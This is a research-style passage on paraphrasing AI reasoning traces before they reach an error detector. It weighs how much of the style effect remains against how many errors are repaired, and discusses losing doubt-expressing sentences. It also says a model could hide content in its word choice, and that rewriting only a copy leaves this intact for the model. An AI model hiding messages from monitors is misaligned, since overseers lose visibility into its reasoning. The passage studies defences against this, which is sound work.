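Rewriting makes style matter less relative to errors whenever k, the share of the style effect that remains, is smaller than 1 − r, where r is the share of errors the rewriter repairs. A rewriter that removes 60% of the style effect and repairs 10% of the errors meets this condition, since 0.4 is less than 0.9. A developer could estimate k and r by rewriting traces with known errors and traces that differ only in style, then comparing their scores before and after.

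The calculation leaves out the information lost by removing doubt. The paraphraser in von Recum and colleagues' experiment removed more than half of the sentences expressing doubt, and for some models such sentences help predict errors. A better instruction would be to express doubt in a standard form, such as a fixed label for each uncertain step, instead of deleting it. The detector would also have to train on rewritten traces, because otherwise the standard style would be unfamiliar to it.

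Rewriting a copy of a finished trace cannot do everything that rewriting the trace during generation can. If a model stores hidden content in its choice of words, paraphrasing the trace before the model continues may destroy that content, but paraphrasing a copy leaves the original for the model to use. Rewriting a copy also doesn't help correctness probes, because their input is the activations that produced the original text. Neither kind of rewriting can recover an influence that the trace never mentioned.
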